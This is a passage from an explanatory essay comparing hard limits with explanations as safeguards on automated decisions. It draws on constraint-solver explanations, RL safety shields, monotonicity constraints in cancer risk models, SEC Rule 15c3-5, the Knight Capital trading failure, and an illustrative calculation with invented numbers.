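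- For three others, both problems mattered because they affected different satellites. The post-hoc explainer named only the ground contact, so the operator would not have learned that freeing storage would also work.

Khan designed this one small test to bring out such conflicts, and no operators took part. Finding the seven reasons took less than half a second, but a simulated schedule with 200 orders took 14 minutes.

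The scheduler also left out two orders that it could have accepted. No constraint explains their rejection, so the program forces each one in and reports which other orders drop out and how much value the schedule loses. Even this comparison needs a stated objective. If an applicant passes every rule but a bank refuses her because a neural network gave her a poor score, the bank can't give this kind of reason. It needs another method to explain the score, and the law may entitle her to that explanation.

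An exact reason can also be hard to read. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026), a student asks to take Programming Fundamentals in semester 4. The reason this is impossible contains eight constraints on when courses run, which courses must come first and which are compulsory. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (2025) adds that an explanation should use only terms the user knows, not variables that a solver creates for its own calculations.

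Shields have this problem on a larger scale, because they often take the form of huge tables of permitted actions. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the table with short decision trees that answer three questions in turn. Suppose a car is four metres from an obstacle and the shield won't let it keep its speed:

1. Is the situation risky? Yes, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away, where some actions are unsafe.
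2. Which actions are safe? Only braking, because the obstacle is less than 5 metres away.
3. What would happen at the present speed? The car would be two metres from the obstacle after one step, and would then hit it even if it braked.

For a simulated three-lane road, the shield's table had 232,216 entries. The tree for the first question had 57 nodes and classified every state exactly as the shield's risk analysis did. The trees for the second question had about 45 nodes on average. Rieder and colleagues measured only the size of the trees and have not yet tested whether people understand them. The trees also don't explain why the learned policy chose one permitted action over another.

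Some systems give their reasons in words. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule-based program that recommends a lens implant to a short-sighted student and explains that it ruled out laser surgery because he is short of money. To keep the account brief, the program gives one justification even when another is available. A bank that did this could mislead an applicant who breaks two rules, since she might fix one problem and still be refused. *ShieldAgent* (2025), a checker for software agents, returns both a list of the violated rules and a written justification. If a language model writes the justification, someone still has to check it against the list.

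### Explanations that reveal a missing limit

Doctors expect patients with more advanced cancer to have a worse outlook, other things being equal. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, trained models on the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict whether they would live another ten years. Plots of the average prediction at each cancer stage showed that predicted survival sometimes rose as the stage got worse. Two types of model trained on the same data also produced very different curves. The researchers then surveyed clinicians about which inputs should push the prediction in a fixed direction, and retrained the model with those directions as monotonicity constraints, which did not reduce its performance.

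However, the explanation has to show the right thing. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, found a similar fault in a model that predicts whether bladder cancer will return. The usual SHAP plot of the ten most important features did not reveal the fault, because tumour stage was not among the ten and the bars showed only how much each feature mattered. Measures of accuracy and calibration also looked normal.

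A more direct test exposed the fault. For each of 435 patients, a program made one feature worse, such as the tumour stage, kept everything else the same, and checked whether the predicted risk fell. Raising the stage lowered the predicted risk in 74.3% of cases, by up to 21.8 percentage points. The test resembles a counterfactual explanation, but the program could recognise a wrong answer because the researchers had already used medical guidelines to determine how seven features should affect the risk.

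The model fit its data correctly. In the trial used to train it, the cancer returned in 45.1% of patients at the mildest stage and only 28.4% at the next. Abbas and colleagues think doctors probably treated the sicker patients more intensively. If so, a clinic that used the model to decide who needs less treatment could harm the patients whom treatment had been protecting.

Monotonicity constraints removed every reversal, as they do by design. The model's AUC was 0.723 with them and 0.718 without, a difference that could be due to chance. But unlike a doctor, the constrained model makes almost no use of tumour stage, which fell to 17th of 18 features in importance, and relies on other information instead. The results come from a single trial, so the model still needs testing on other patients.

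Readable models can also need a constraint to correct an error. The intensive-care score in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) at first gave patients in the deepest coma a lower risk than some more responsive patients. The researchers could see this in the score itself and added a constraint to prevent it.

Explanations can also reveal a limit that blocks too much. If a company records which rule caused each rejection, a reviewer can examine the rejections rule by rule. In the airline experiment, this showed that the baggage gate's rejections were almost always mistaken. If the log had contained only "call rejected", those rejections would have been mixed in with the ones from gates that worked.

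### Limits that make explanations more informative

Common explanation methods become informative once the model's complexity has a known limit. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* links this to the observation that maps of which pixels affect an image classifier's output are often noisy for ordinary networks, but people can often make sense of them when small changes to the image have little effect on the output.

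Monotonicity helps in a similar way. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved her on an income of £45,000. If the score can never fall as income or savings rise, any income of at least £45,000 would be enough, as long as her savings don't fall and nothing else changes. The constraint lets her plan around the explanation without making it longer.

The SHAP values also changed for the bladder cancer model. The table gives the share of cases in which a feature's SHAP value contradicted medical expectation.

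| Feature | Before the constraints | After the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ (a flat, aggressive growth) | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| Tumour stage | 94.7% | 2.1% |
| Tumour grade | 91.3% | 0.4% |
| Age | 38.9% | 10.8% |
| Number of tumours | 8.4% | 4.5% |

The constraints apply to the model's predictions. They don't guarantee anything about SHAP values, which average over many other patients, so the remaining conflicts don't mean that the constraints failed. A doctor who wants to know whether a worse stage could ever lower the predicted risk should therefore rely on the constraint rather than the SHAP value.

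Limits on which inputs can occur can also rule out redundant explanations. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, study explanations that name just enough facts to guarantee a decision. If a program accepts anyone who is female or pregnant, a pregnant woman has two such explanations, but the second adds nothing because only women can be pregnant. In another of their examples, one feature decides the outcome and is "yes" exactly when at least half of the others are. With 21 features, a person for whom all of them are "yes" would have 184,757 explanations. If the method takes the link between the features into account, only the explanation that names the deciding feature remains. However, these explanations are much harder to compute.

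### Checks before a share order reaches the market

Share trading combines limits with human review by law. Brokers' programs send orders to exchanges faster than people can read them, and in 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires checks before an order enters the market. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject:

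- orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit;
- orders that are outside suitable limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates;
- orders that fail any legal requirement that applies before entry, such as a ban on a person trading a certain share.

These checks compare an order with a number, a list or other orders, and require no explanation of why the trading program generated the order. The rule also requires that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review those controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

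Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, showed what can happen when a check is missing. On August 1, 2012, it bought and sold shares by mistake for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The fault was in ordinary software, not a learned model. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician updating Knight's order router missed one of its eight servers. The update reused a switch that, on the old server, started a function Knight had abandoned years earlier. That function no longer registered when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept trading and turned 212 orders into 4 million trades.

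Knight had checks at earlier stages but no adequate check at the point where orders left its router. A program there could have compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop new orders. Knight relied on staff to watch a monitoring tool that showed no limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. At the average rate, these positions grew by $2 million in less than a second, so only an automatic block could have enforced the limit.

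Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the abandoned function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading started, staff tried to repair the router while it was still sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function there too. A correct explanation would have led them to the eighth server, but they needed something to stop the orders while they looked.

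Knight had also learned too little from an earlier failure. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added safeguards to the system involved but did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

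One firm's failure can't show how many losses such checks prevent elsewhere, and a firm can have a limit that isn't sensible. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, covers the rule in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* lists firms' unreasonable capital and credit limits among its findings. ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* adds that firms should also review completed trades for possible manipulation, which may not be visible in any single order. Democratic members of a House committee have asked the SEC for its position on AI agents trading through retail brokers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

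### A comparison with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show how much each approach might contribute. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them harmful. A limit stops 80 of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the other 9,900. Half of all the harms are reversible, and explanations lead reviewers to undo 40% of those.

| Approach | Harms left | Good decisions blocked |
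|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0 |
| Explanations only | 80 | 0 |
| Limit only | 20 | about 50 |
| Both | 16 | about 50 |

Let c be the share of harms that the limit stops, r the share that is reversible and u the share of reversible harms that reviewers undo. Out of 100 harms, the number left is

- 100 × (1 − r × u) with explanations only;
- 100 × (1 − c) with the limit only;
- 100 × (1 − c) × (1 − r × u) with both.

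The limit therefore prevents more harm than explanations whenever c is greater than r × u, which is 20% here. The next table varies c and r and keeps u at 40%.

| Harms the limit stops | Reversible harms | Left with explanations only | Left with the limit only | Left with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 80% | All | 60 | 20 | 12 |
| 30% | All | 60 | 70 | 42 |
| 20% | Half | 80 | 80 | 64 |
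| 10% | Half | 80 | 90 | 72 |

Explanations work better than limits when people can specify few of the harms in advance and can reverse most of them. If a limit stops 80% of all harms, reviewers using explanations would have to undo more than 80% to do better. They could do that only if nearly every harm were reversible and they noticed nearly every one.

The combined figure assumes that the harms the limit misses are as easy to notice as the rest. They may be harder to notice, since people tend to write rules against obvious harms. If reviewers undid only 10% of the reversible harms that got past the limit, 19 harms would remain instead of 16. The calculation also assumes that reviewers never reverse a good decision, although in the lending experiment people given explanations often abandoned correct answers.

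The choice also depends on the good decisions that the limit blocks. In the original example, the limit prevents 60 more harms than explanations do but blocks about 50 good decisions, so it is the better choice if blocking a good decision is less than about 1.2 times as bad as a harm. If the limit stopped only 30% of harms, it would prevent just 10 more than explanations, and it would be the better choice only if blocking a good decision were less than a fifth as bad as a harm.

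Even with an error rate of 0.5%, about 50 of the limit's 130 blocks are mistakes, because good decisions are much more common than harmful ones. If the system showed people which rule had blocked them, some of those wrongly blocked could get the mistake corrected. If 40% of those wrongly blocked succeeded, about 30 good decisions would remain blocked.
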